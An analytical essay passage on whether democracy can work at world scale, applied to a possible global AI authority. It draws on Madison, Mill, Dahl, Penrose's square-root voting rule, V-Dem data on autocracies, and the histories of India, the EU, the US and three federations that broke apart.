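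Critics of the proposed United States Constitution used Montesquieu's argument to oppose uniting thirteen states under one government. James Madison replied in *The Federalist 10* (1787) that size was an advantage. He worried about factions, which he defined as groups of citizens acting on a shared passion or interest that conflicts with other people's rights or the good of the community. He thought free people would always form factions, most often over property. The majority can outvote a minority faction, but a majority faction can use the law to oppress other people.

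A small society contains few interests, so one of them can easily make up a majority. A large society contains more, so a majority is less likely to share a reason for harming the rest. If it does, its members will find it harder to discover their strength and act together. Madison also expected large districts to elect better representatives, because voters would have more good candidates to choose from and cheating would be harder.

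If an oppressive movement has a 30% chance of winning control of any one region, independently of the others, its chance of controlling a majority is about 22% with three regions, 6% with thirteen and practically zero with 193. As with Forethought's coalition of democracies, the protection from having many regions is weaker if a shared cause, such as a worldwide depression, could affect them all at once.

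The distribution of wealth could be a shared cause of this kind. More than four in five people live outside the countries the World Bank classes as high-income. Madison listed "an equal division of property" among the projects he considered wicked and thought a large union would make less likely, but in a world federation most voters might gain from it. Many people would consider the result just rather than oppressive, but rich countries would still expect to be outvoted, which gives them a reason not to join.

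Madison relied partly on distance to keep an unjust majority from organising, but a majority can now organise by phone within hours. Easier communication also makes Kant's worry less serious, because citizens of a vast state can more easily act together against bad laws. Madison's hope and Kant's fear both depend on large numbers of people finding it hard to cooperate, so anyone reassured by Madison has to accept some of Kant's warning. If billions of voters cannot organise, a small, well-organised group such as the AI industry may get its way instead.

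Madison accepted that a larger republic is not always better, because a representative with too many constituents knows too little about their circumstances. The US Constitution allowed at most one representative for every 30,000 people. At that ratio, a world assembly would have about 270,000 members. In an assembly of 1,000, each member would represent about 8 million people. Regional governments could deal with local matters, as the states did in Madison's union, but most voters would never get an answer from their representative in the world assembly.

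### Whether democracy needs one people

In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill called free institutions "next to impossible" in a country made up of different nationalities. He argued that people who lack fellow-feeling, especially if they speak different languages, read different news and trust different leaders, so they cannot form the united public opinion that keeps a government in check.

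Mill did not think a common language was essential, since Switzerland had a strong national feeling despite its several languages. He also set three conditions for a lasting federation: its peoples must have enough sympathy for one another, its members must be too weak to rely on their own defences, and none may be far stronger than the rest. The United States and China can each rely on their own defences and are probably far stronger than the other members would be, and their relations in 2026 suggest little sympathy.

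A modern version of the dispute arose over the European Union. In October 1993 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court allowed the country to ratify the Maastricht Treaty, which created the EU, but limited how much power the EU could take over. The court held that democracy depends on social conditions that law alone cannot create, such as constant free debate and citizens' ability to deal with the authorities in their own language. As long as Europe lacked enough of these conditions, it reasoned, the EU's democratic authority had to come mainly through national parliaments, and the German parliament had to keep substantial powers.

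Dieter Grimm, a judge at the court who did not sit on that case, developed the argument in *Does Europe Need a Constitution?* (1995). He claimed that a democracy needs a demos, a people who see themselves as one political community and accept being outvoted by one another. They need not share ancestry, but they do need parties, associations and media through which to argue with one another. Grimm found very few of these at the European level and considered language the biggest obstacle. Without such institutions, he thought, giving the European Parliament more power would produce the form of democracy without the substance.

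The obstacle is much larger for the whole world. The EU has 24 official languages, while humanity speaks about 7,000. Only about one person in five speaks English. Machine translation could help members of a world parliament follow a debate, but it would not by itself create a newspaper or a political party that people in both Lagos and Osaka trusted.

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas replied to Grimm that democratic institutions can help to create a demos. In the nineteenth century, schools, newspapers and conscription taught strangers to think of themselves as one nation. A European constitution could start a similar process by giving Europeans common decisions to argue about. This is a good answer to the view that nations are natural, but it leaves open what would hold a federation together until a demos formed. Habermas did not extend this argument to a world state. In *The Postnational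 Constellation* (1998) he argued that a democratic community has to distinguish members from outsiders, which a community of all human beings cannot do.

The political scientist Kalypso Nicolaïdis argues that a union doesn't need a single people. In what she calls a demoicracy (from *demoi*, the plural of *demos*), several peoples govern together but not as one. Each keeps its own democracy, respects the others' laws and takes their interests into account. For example, an American regulator might accept Australian safety tests and let Australians give evidence at its hearings. But this arrangement depends on consent, so any people can refuse a common rule. Refusing would often be tolerable for a rule on consumer products, but not if one country's refusal put all the others in danger.

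In *Crafting State-Nations* (2011), Alfred Stepan, Juan Linz and Yogendra Yadav offer another reply to Mill. A nation-state tries to make its cultural and political boundaries match, while a state-nation protects several cultures and also encourages everyone to be loyal to the common state. It might give some regions extra self-government and recognise several official languages. The book's main example is India, where a person can feel both Tamil and Indian. If the book is right, democracy needs much less uniformity than Mill thought, but it still needs loyalty to common institutions. A world federation would have to build that loyalty without a shared struggle for independence or an outside rival.

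How much fellow-feeling people need before they accept an authority's decisions depends on what it decides. A Brazilian might accept a limit on training runs that foreigners had voted for, much as airlines follow international safety standards, but would be far less likely to accept a world income tax or conscription. The lack of a demos is a serious objection to a general world government, but a weaker one to an authority over AI alone. The objection would become more serious if the AI authority banned a system that most people in a large country wanted.

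### Dahl's doubts about international democracy

The American political scientist Robert Dahl argued in *Can international organizations be democratic?* (1999) that international organisations are not democratic and probably cannot be. He thought most citizens, even in established democracies, have little influence over foreign policy because they rarely have the information or interest to control it. They are further still from an international body, where he expected decisions to come mainly from bargaining among officials and national leaders.

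Dahl had set out the underlying trade-off in a 1994 article, *A Democratic Dilemma*. Citizens can have real influence in a small political unit, but the unit may be unable to deal with the problems that matter most to them. A larger unit can deal with more of those problems, but each citizen has less influence.

The trade-off varies by country. Barbados has about 282,000 people, so a Barbadian's share of a world electorate would be about 29,000 times smaller than their share of the national one, while an American's would be only about 24 times smaller. A Barbadian could still have more reason than an American to welcome a world vote on AI, since Barbados has so little control over it now.

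In his lecture *The Past and Future of Democracy*, Dahl (1999) listed the minimum that a country-sized democracy needs. Citizens must elect the officials who control policy, in frequent and fair elections. They also need free expression, independent sources of information and the right to form parties and other associations, and all adult permanent residents must have these rights. If a world parliament had to meet the same standard, the Chinese government would have to allow opposition parties and a free press.

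Defenders of international bodies can answer that Dahl's standard is too strict, since democracies already leave many decisions to courts, central banks and regulators that voters do not control directly. An international agency with a narrow task could publish its reasons, submit to judicial review and answer to elected governments. It could also extend democracy by giving people some influence over a foreign laboratory that might harm them. This is a good defence of a small agency, but a world agency would have no elected parliament above it that could change its governing law, as a national parliament can for a central bank. Each country could keep a similar power by reserving the right to leave, but then countries with lax oversight could leave too.

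Dahl's own account of history is another reason not to treat his conclusion as final. From about 500 BC until the eighteenth century, most thinkers on popular government believed it suited only small units such as city-states. By the 1830s the United States had made that belief hard to defend. Dahl asked whether people a century from now will regard national democracy as obsolete. But he stressed that the move from city-states to nations required elected legislatures, political parties and new attitudes among citizens. A world democracy would probably need inventions of similar importance.

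### Three ways of counting votes

Even people who agreed to a world assembly would disagree about how to count its votes. The figures below use UN population estimates for 2023 and treat the UN's 193 members as the voters.

**One state, one vote** is the rule in the UN General Assembly. A majority of all members is 97 states, and the 97 smallest have a combined population of 278 million, which is 3.4% of humanity and slightly less than the population of Indonesia. The Assembly requires two-thirds of the votes cast on important questions, but the 129 smallest members, two-thirds of the total, have only 8.7% of the world's population.

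**One person, one vote** would give India about 2,700 times as many votes as Malta. The seven most populous countries (India, China, the United States, Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil) would together have a majority. In a parliament with 1,000 seats, India would get about 178, while 92 UN members would have too few people for a whole seat. India's members might not vote together if they came from several parties. If the Indian government cast all of India's votes, Indians who disagreed with it would not be represented.

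**The square-root rule** is a compromise that the British scientist Lionel Penrose proposed in 1946. He assumed that each country's people vote on how the country should vote. One person's vote decides the outcome only if everyone else is evenly split. If people vote as randomly as tossed coins, the chance of this is roughly

√(2 ÷ (π × number of voters))

If every inhabitant voted, the chance that one person's vote would decide their country's position would be about 1 in 47,500 in India and 1 in 915 in Malta, or 52 times higher in Malta. To cancel this advantage, India needs 52 times Malta's voting power, although its population is about 2,700 times Malta's. In general, a country's voting power should be proportional to the square root of its population.

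The assumption about coin tosses is doubtful, because people in the same country follow the same news and parties. Andrew Gelman, Jonathan Katz and Joseph Bafumi studied actual elections and found that results are not much closer in large electorates than in small ones, though Penrose's assumption implies they should be. If they are right, the square-root rule gives small countries too much weight. A state's share of the votes can also differ from its power. If three states have 49, 49 and 2 votes and a decision needs 51, any two of them can win, so the smallest has as much power as the others.

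| | One state, one vote | Square root | One person, one vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| India's share of the votes | 0.5% | 5% | 18% |
| China's share | 0.5% | 5% | 18% |
| United States' share | 0.5% | 2% | 4% |
| Share of the 97 smallest members | 50% | 17% | 3% |
| Fewest states that could form a majority | 97 | 36 | 7 |
| Smallest share of humanity that could win | 3% | about 20% | just over 50% |

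The square-root rule mainly benefits middle-sized countries. The 89 members from Bangladesh down to Togo would have 64% of the votes with 45% of the people. The United States has most of the leading AI developers but would get no more than about 4% of the votes under any rule in the table, so it would be unlikely to accept any of these rules. Forethought's weighted votes avoid this problem by giving the United States a majority and leaving most countries out.

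A double majority would require both 97 states and more than half of the world's population to approve a decision. This would protect small and large countries from each other. It would also make decisions easier to block, since either the seven most populous countries or the 97 smallest could do so. That would be a good safeguard against oppressive laws, but dangerous if the assembly had to act quickly to stop an unsafe AI project.

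### Votes cast by autocracies

All these rules count everyone living under a government, whether or not they chose it. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 74% of the world's people lived in autocracies at the end of 2025, up from 50% in 2005. Only 7% lived in liberal democracies, which combine free elections with effective courts, legislatures and civil liberties. The V-Dem Institute in Sweden produces the report using assessments by thousands of experts. It classifies China as a closed autocracy and the United States as an electoral democracy, downgraded from a liberal one in 2025.

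Under this classification, 87 UN members are autocracies and 85 are democracies. The remaining 21, which V-Dem does not rate, are mostly small island states. If each state had one vote and voted strictly by type of government, these 21 would hold the balance of power with only 2.7 million people between them. In practice, autocracies do not vote as a single bloc, and some are rivals.

Autocracies would have 45% of the votes under one state, one vote, about 61% under the square-root rule and about 73% if votes were proportional to population. Weighting votes by population treats people most equally, but of the three rules it would give the most power to governments that their people cannot freely remove. A resolution backed by governments representing 60% of humanity might have the support of far fewer people, and polls could not measure that support where people are afraid to answer.

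The figures depend heavily on India, which V-Dem classifies as an electoral autocracy, a country that holds multiparty elections but falls short on conditions such as free expression. By this measure, Our World in Data reports that the number of people with democratic rights fell from 3.9 billion in 2016 to 2.2 billion in 2025, and India's 1.4 billion people account for most of the fall. The Indian government rejects such ratings, and some other indices still rate India as a flawed democracy. If India counts as a democracy, the autocracies' share falls to about 56% under the square-root rule and 55% by population, still a majority. Nord and colleagues acknowledge uncertainty about other countries near the dividing line and put the number of autocracies between 84 and 105.

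An assembly could admit only democracies, but it would then represent about a quarter of humanity and exclude China. It could instead require every country to hold free elections for its seats in the assembly, but China would probably refuse to join on those terms. The UN includes nearly every state because it admits governments of every kind, but for the same reason a majority vote there does not prove popular consent.

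## What large federations show: India, the European Union and the United States

India, the European Union and the United States together have about 2.2 billion people, more than a quarter of humanity. All three hold elections across territories that Montesquieu would have thought far too large for a republic. Although the EU is not a state, their histories are some evidence that people with different languages and interests will accept being outvoted by one another. The Soviet Union, Yugoslavia and Czechoslovakia are evidence against this, since each broke up within three years of its first competitive elections in decades.

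### India at independence

India had about 340 million people in 1947, and fewer than one in five could read. The partition of British India into India and Pakistan drove perhaps 15 million people from their homes that year and killed at least several hundred thousand. The new government also had to absorb more than 500 princely states, which local rulers had run under British supervision. The constitution of 1950 still gave every adult the vote immediately. About 173 million people were eligible to vote in the first general election, in 1951 and 1952. Parties used picture symbols so that people who could not read could take part.

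Language was the most obvious threat to the union. Jawaharlal Nehru, the first prime minister, feared that states drawn around languages would try to leave. In December 1952 a campaigner for a Telugu-speaking state died on hunger strike, riots followed, and Nehru agreed to create the state. Parliament redrew most of the map along linguistic lines in 1956. The constitution had also provided for Hindi to replace English in central government by 1965, but deadly protests in the Tamil-speaking south led the government to keep both.

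These concessions seem to have strengthened the union, because a Tamil politician could win power at home without leaving India. Pakistan handled a similar problem much worse. Its leaders at first refused to make Bengali an official language, although more than half the population spoke it. When a party from the Bengali-speaking east won a national majority in 1970, the army would not let it govern, and the east became Bangladesh after a war.

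### Central rule and the Emergency

India's central government is unusually strong for a federation. Parliament can divide or merge states without their consent, and Article 356 of the constitution lets the central government take over a state that, in its judgement, can no longer be governed constitutionally. The central government has used this power more than 100 times, often against political opponents. In 1977 a new government dismissed nine state governments run by the party it had just defeated. That party returned to power in 1980 and dismissed nine state governments run by its rivals.

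In 1994 India's Supreme Court ruled that judges could review the national government's takeovers of state governments, and that a vote in the state assembly should normally settle whether a state government still had a majority. Takeovers then became much rarer. A recent one was in Manipur in February 2025, during ethnic violence that had displaced as many as 70,000 people, according to Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026). A world authority might want a similar power over a country that sheltered a reckless AI laboratory, but India took 44 years to effectively limit its version.

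The worst abuse of central power began in June 1975, two weeks after a court found Prime Minister Indira Gandhi guilty of breaking election law. Her government declared a state of emergency, jailed more than 100,000 people without trial, censored the press and postponed the next election. It also sterilised millions of people, many of them under pressure or by force. Gandhi called an election in January 1977, apparently expecting to win, but her party lost power and she lost her own seat. The next government changed the constitution to make such an emergency harder to declare.

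India recovered from the Emergency without being liberated by a foreign army, which suggests that a very large state can recover from tyranny without outside help. But the recovery depended on Indira Gandhi choosing to hold an election and accepting the result, and a ruler with more to fear from losing office might have done neither.

### The dispute over India's recent decline

India's democracy is again in dispute. V-Dem classifies the country as an electoral autocracy. In 2025 it gave India 0.38 out of 1 for electoral democracy and 0.26 for liberal democracy, ranking it 106th and 105th in the world, according to the Indian news outlet Mathrubhumi. The liberal score has fallen by 0.309 since 2008. Nord and colleagues attribute the decline to pressure on journalists, civil society and the opposition under Prime Minister Narendra Modi and his Hindu nationalist party, the BJP.

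Freedom House, an American organisation, scores each country from 0 to 4 on 25 questions. India's total for 2025 was 62 out of 100, rated "Partly Free". Freedom House gave India full marks for choosing its prime minister and parliament in free and fair elections, but only half marks on press freedom and freedom of assembly. Its evidence includes the fact that 115 of the 121 political leaders a financial-crime agency investigated between 2014 and 2024 belonged to opposition parties.

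Critics object to both the methods and the results. Sanyal and Arora, who worked for the prime minister's economic council but wrote in their own names, complain in *Why India Does Poorly on Global Perception Indices* (2022) that Freedom House also rated India "Partly Free" during the Emergency and during the economic reforms of 1991 to 1996. They add that V-Dem's scores stayed high on facts such as who may vote and fell mainly where experts made judgements. Babones, in *Inside the V-Dem Rankings*, points out that V-Dem rated India's elections in 2019 to 2021 as less free and fair than in 1976, at the height of the Emergency.

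Open Magazine's *Assembly Elections 2026* (2026) quotes four scholars working with V-Dem, who say the recent global decline in democracy began with freedom of expression and organisation and is not due to worse elections in countries that still hold them. V-Dem's director, Staffan Lindberg, rejected the charge of bias in an interview with the Indian news site Article 14. He said that more than 30 experts had assessed India and that V-Dem did not base its rankings on media reports.

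The complaint about the "Partly Free" label is weak, because a three-grade scale will put very different situations in the same grade. Expert judgement is also hard to avoid. Every adult in the Soviet Union could vote, so a measure based only on voting rights would have rated it highly. Babones's comparison is a stronger objection, at least to V-Dem's election scores. In the 2024 election the BJP won 240 of 543 seats and needed allies to stay in power, which is hard to reconcile with calling India an autocracy.

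The evidence that civil liberties have declined in India is stronger than the evidence for giving its political system any particular label. A government of more than a billion people can evidently still lose votes it wanted to win, but it can also make life much harder for its critics while elections continue.

### What the comparative studies found

A single country might be a lucky exception, so political scientists have looked for patterns across many. Koenig-Archibugi's *Is global democracy possible?* (2011) reviews this research to see whether the world lacks anything democracy requires. He treats a world democracy as possible unless it would fail to meet a condition that research gives some reason to consider necessary.

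One supposed condition is cultural similarity. Fish and Brooks (2004), in *Does Diversity Hurt Democracy?*, compared 166 countries and found that ethnic, linguistic and religious divisions had no significant effect on democracy once they allowed for other factors such as national income. However, Gerring, Hoffman and Zarecki (2018), in *The Diverse Effects of Diversity on Democracy*, found that ethnic and linguistic diversity improves the prospects for democracy, while religious diversity reduces them.

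Wealth is not strictly necessary either. Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi found that between 1950 and 1990 democracies began at almost any level of income, though richer ones were more likely to last. As for equality, Tatu Vanhanen examined 170 countries and found 11 democracies where wealth and other resources were less widely spread than his theory required. The Gini coefficient measures income inequality from 0, where everyone has the same income, to 100, where one person has it all. Brazil and South Africa were democracies in the 1990s with scores of about 59. The whole world scored 64 in 1998.

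The evidence on how a country's size relates to democracy is mixed. Andrew Rose studied more than 200 countries from 1960 to 2000, controlling for 27 other factors. Countries with larger populations scored better on democracy and political rights in two well-known indices, but a third index showed no clear effect. Niessen and Veenendaal, in *How to Make Small Beautiful*, note that small states are on average more likely to be democracies. Both results can be true, since many small democracies are islands with other advantages.

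In *Population and Politics* (2020), Gerring and Veenendaal combine fieldwork in small states and islands with comparisons between and within countries. They find that the effect of size depends on what one measures. Their analysis, which includes voter turnout, finds that people in larger communities take less part in politics and feel they have less influence. Niessen and Veenendaal add that small states suffer more from personal rule and the exchange of favours for votes, while large ones tend to have stronger institutional checks. These findings give some support to both Kant's fear of inattentive citizens and Madison's hope that size makes power harder to capture.

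India matters to Koenig-Archibugi because it lacked several conditions favourable to democracy at once. It was poor, huge and divided by caste and religion, and in 1991 it had twelve languages with at least 13 million speakers each. The only necessary condition he finds missing from the world is enough central political power to protect voting rights and get members to comply with decisions. He concludes that global democracy may be unlikely but is not impossible.

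That conclusion is careful and fairly modest, since a condition can matter a great deal without being necessary. The world has almost six times as many people as India, so any estimate of how a world democracy would behave goes far beyond the data. Comparing existing countries also introduces a bias, because when a divided country breaks up, its less diverse successors enter the data and the failure itself may drop out.

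### How the European Union decides

The EU is the best example of countries accepting majority decisions without becoming one state. Most EU laws need the approval of both the directly elected European Parliament and the Council, in which national ministers vote. The Council usually decides by qualified majority, which means at least 55% of the members, or 15 of 27, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Thirteen members can block a law, and so can four if they represent more than 35% of the population. Governments use this process to adopt rules on trade, the environment and the single market, including the AI Act.

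If the UN's members used the EU's qualified majority rule, a decision would need the support of 107 states representing 65% of the world's population. India and China together have just over 35%, so they could block any decision with the support of two other states, however small.

Europeans accept majority votes partly because a government that loses one, on car emissions for example, still controls the matters its citizens care about most. Taxes, most foreign policy, the admission of new members and changes to the treaties still require every government's agreement. Each country keeps its own army and police and runs its own schools, hospitals and pensions. The EU's budget is only about 1% of its members' combined income.

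The EU also relies on its members' courts and officials to enforce its law, and no European police force can arrest a minister who refuses to apply it. The European Commission can sue a government in the EU's Court of Justice, which can impose fines. Koenig-Archibugi cites research by Michael Zürn and colleagues showing that members mostly comply anyway, so law can be effective without a central monopoly of force. A narrow AI authority could work similarly, provided its members had independent courts and wanted to stay in.

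### Hungary and Poland

The system works much less well when a national government takes control of the courts that should apply EU law. After 2015 Poland's Law and Justice party filled the constitutional court with its supporters and set up a body that could punish judges. Viktor Orbán's government in Hungary had started in 2010 and went further. By Nord and colleagues' measure, Hungary's liberal democracy score fell by 0.451 between 2009 and 2025, the largest drop in their list of declines from a stable starting point.

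The EU can suspend the voting rights of a member that seriously and persistently violates its values, but only if every other government agrees that the violation has occurred. The Commission began this procedure against Poland in 2017, and the European Parliament began it against Hungary in 2018. Each country promised to protect the other, so neither lost its vote.

Financial pressure had more effect. In 2021 the Court of Justice fined Poland €1 million a day over its treatment of judges. Poland refused to pay, so the Commission deducted the fines from Poland's EU funds. The EU also held back much larger sums from both countries. Polish voters removed Law and Justice from power in October 2023, and the Commission released the funds a few months later. Nord and colleagues now count Poland among the countries becoming more democratic. The lost money may have helped the opposition, but its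 effect is hard to separate from that of everything else voters disliked.

Hungary used its veto to bargain. In December 2023 the Commission released €10.2 billion to Hungary, a day before a summit at which Orbán had threatened to block membership talks with Ukraine. At the summit, he left the room while the other leaders agreed to the talks. The Commission said Hungary had met its conditions on judicial independence, but the European Parliament suspected a deal and sued. Nord and colleagues, writing shortly before Hungary's election in April 2026, still classed the country as an electoral autocracy.

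Withholding money works on countries that receive more than they pay in. It would have little effect on the United States or China in a world federation, since both would probably pay in more than they received.

### The United States before and after 1787

The thirteen American states first tried something closer to an alliance than a federation. Under the Articles of Confederation, in force from 1781, each state had one vote in Congress. Congress could declare war and borrow money, but it could not tax anyone or regulate trade. It asked the states for money, and they paid only a fraction of what it requested. Any change to the Articles needed the consent of all thirteen states, so Rhode Island blocked a tax on imports by itself. When indebted farmers rebelled in Massachusetts in 1786, Congress could not raise the troops to help, and wealthy merchants paid for the militia that defeated the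 rebels.

The Constitution of 1787 gave the federal government its own taxes, courts and officials. It could now apply its laws directly to individuals instead of relying on state governments that it had no good way to compel. A world authority over AI would face the same choice between instructing the American government to stop a laboratory and having the power to order the laboratory itself to stop.

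The founders also avoided the problem of unanimity by breaking their own rules. The Articles required all thirteen states to agree, but the Constitution took effect after nine had accepted it. Rhode Island held out until 1790 and joined shortly after the new Senate voted to cut off its trade. This early use of market access to bring in a reluctant member worked on a very small state surrounded by the others, but it would be much harder to repeat with a large economy.

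The US Constitution had no rule on whether a state could leave. Some Americans thought the states had made a contract they could end, while others thought the people had created a permanent union. Politicians kept this disagreement from causing a war for seventy years. In 1832 South Carolina declared a federal tariff void, and a compromise on the tariff ended the dispute without fighting. Compromises over slavery did not last. Eleven states left after Abraham Lincoln's election in 1860, and civil war followed.

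Slavery caused the Civil War, so a clause forbidding secession might not have prevented it. But uncertainty about whether states could secede let both sides believe that the law supported them, and it let the southern states organise an army before the federal government had decided what to do. The EU's treaties, by contrast, have explicitly allowed any member to leave since 2009, and Britain did so in 2020 without violence. A right to leave makes war less likely, but it would also let a country withdraw from AI rules just when they began to restrain it.

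The federal victory in the Civil War did not make the whole country democratic, because the southern states kept most Black citizens from voting until the Voting Rights Act of 1965. Koenig-Archibugi cites Francisco Gonzalez and Desmond King's argument that the federal government's weak presence in the South allowed these abuses. A federation that does not intervene in its members' affairs cannot protect minorities from abuse by those members.

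American institutions are not secure either, despite their age. Nord and colleagues report that Congress's measured ability to restrain the president fell by a third in 2025, to its lowest point in over a century, although elections remained largely unaffected. They also count nearly 40 federal lawsuits, mostly against states and cities governed by the opposing party. Those governments can still resist in court, which is one of the protections federalism is meant to provide.

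### Three federations that broke up

The Soviet Union's fifteen republics had a constitutional right to leave, but it had no practical effect while the Communist Party ran all of them. Mikhail Gorbachev allowed competitive elections from 1989. The republics' new leaders could then claim a popular mandate, which Gorbachev lacked because voters had never elected him president. In March 1991 about three-quarters of those voting chose to keep a reformed union, though six republics refused to take part. The failed coup in August destroyed the central government's remaining authority. In December more than 90% of Ukrainian voters chose independence, and the union dissolved that month.

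Yugoslavia had a shared presidency with eight members, one for each of its six republics and the two provinces within Serbia. By 1989, Serbia's leader, Slobodan Milošević, had brought both provinces and Montenegro under his allies' control, which gave him four of the eight votes. Slovenia and Croatia no longer trusted the presidency to protect them and declared independence in June 1991. The federal army increasingly sided with Serbia, and several republics had their own forces. The wars of the following decade killed more than 100,000 people.

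Czechoslovakia split peacefully. A constitutional change needed the votes of three-fifths of the Czech deputies and three-fifths of the Slovak deputies in one chamber, so 31 of the parliament's 300 members could block it. After the 1992 election, Czech and Slovak leaders with incompatible economic plans could not agree on a government. They dissolved the country at the end of that year without a referendum, although polls suggested that most people in both halves wanted to keep it.

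Diversity alone does not explain these failures, since India is more diverse than any of the three. *Diversity, Conflict, and Democracy*, a statistical study of the post-communist region, found no evidence that social divisions made civil conflict more likely or democracy less likely. The balance between members seems to matter more.

| Union | Largest member's share of the population | Could a member lawfully leave? | What happened |
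|---|---|---|---|
| India | Uttar Pradesh, about 17% | No | Has survived, with several armed separatist conflicts |
| European Union | Germany, about 19% | Yes, since 2009 | Britain left peacefully |
| United States in 1860 | New York, about 12% | Disputed | Civil war, then reunion |
| Soviet Union | Russia, about 51% | Yes, on paper | Dissolved in 1991 |
| Yugoslavia | Serbia, about 42% | Disputed | Broke up in war from 1991 |
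| Czechoslovakia | Czech lands, about 66% | Yes, by referendum from 1991 | Divided peacefully at the end of 1992 |

A dominant member of a federation frightens the others and can manage without them. Russia's own leaders helped end the Soviet Union because they could govern Russia without Gorbachev. The political scientist Henry Hale argues that federations divided along ethnic lines are particularly likely to collapse when one region is this dominant.

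The order of elections also seems to matter. Juan Linz and Alfred Stepan point out that politicians in the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia first won real popular mandates in the republics, which gave them strong reason to appeal to local grievances. India held national and state elections together from the start, and the Congress party, which had led the independence movement, competed in nearly every region. A world federation would begin more like Yugoslavia, with experienced national politicians and no world parties.

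The three federations that failed had much in common besides their structure. A single party had held each together without free elections, and all three were in economic trouble when the party's power collapsed. Six cases are too few to show how much each factor contributed.

### What does not carry over to the world

A world federation would have at least two members that could manage without the others, as Russia could in the Soviet Union. The United States alone accounted for more than a third of the world's military spending in 2024, and most leading AI laboratories are American. By population, the federation would resemble the unions that survived, since its largest member, India, would have about 18% of the total, but population is a poor measure of power between states.

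Unlike India, the EU and the United States, a world federation would have no outside rival to fear. The American states united partly because they feared Britain and Spain. The EU developed under American military protection against the Soviet Union, and India has fought wars with Pakistan and China. A dangerous AI system might take the place of such a rival if everyone recognised the danger, but a government that thinks it can control the system may see an advantage in keeping it.

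A world government would span wider income gaps than the European Union or the United States does. Output per person in the Netherlands is about twice Bulgaria's, and Massachusetts has a similar lead over Mississippi. American output per person is about eight times India's, even after adjusting for prices, and dozens of times that of the poorest countries. High-income countries produce roughly $65 trillion a year. If they gave 1% of it to the poorer half of the world, roughly 4 billion people, each would receive about $160 a year. That would help many families a great deal but barely narrow the gap, so poorer voters would have reason to demand much more. An authority limited to AI could avoid most of this conflict, though not arguments over who may use the best models and who profits from them.

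Nine members of a world federation would start with nuclear weapons. India's states, by contrast, have police forces but no armies. The American states that left the Union in 1861 had to build an army largely from scratch, and the war still lasted four years. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan did give up the nuclear weapons left on their territory after the Soviet collapse, but Russia controlled the launch codes, and the three new states wanted international recognition and aid. The United States and China would have no comparable reason to hand over theirs.

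**Autocratic members.** The EU admits only democracies and has still struggled with one or two members that moved away from democracy. Four-fifths of member governments must agree before the EU can issue even a formal warning that a member may be about to violate its values. Under the same rule, 39 of the UN's 193 members could block a warning, and V-Dem counts 92 autocracies worldwide, nearly all of them UN members. A world federation that admitted every country would have little hope of removing an autocratic member's vote. India avoids part of this problem because one national commission runs the elections in every state, but China would be unlikely to let a world commission run elections there.
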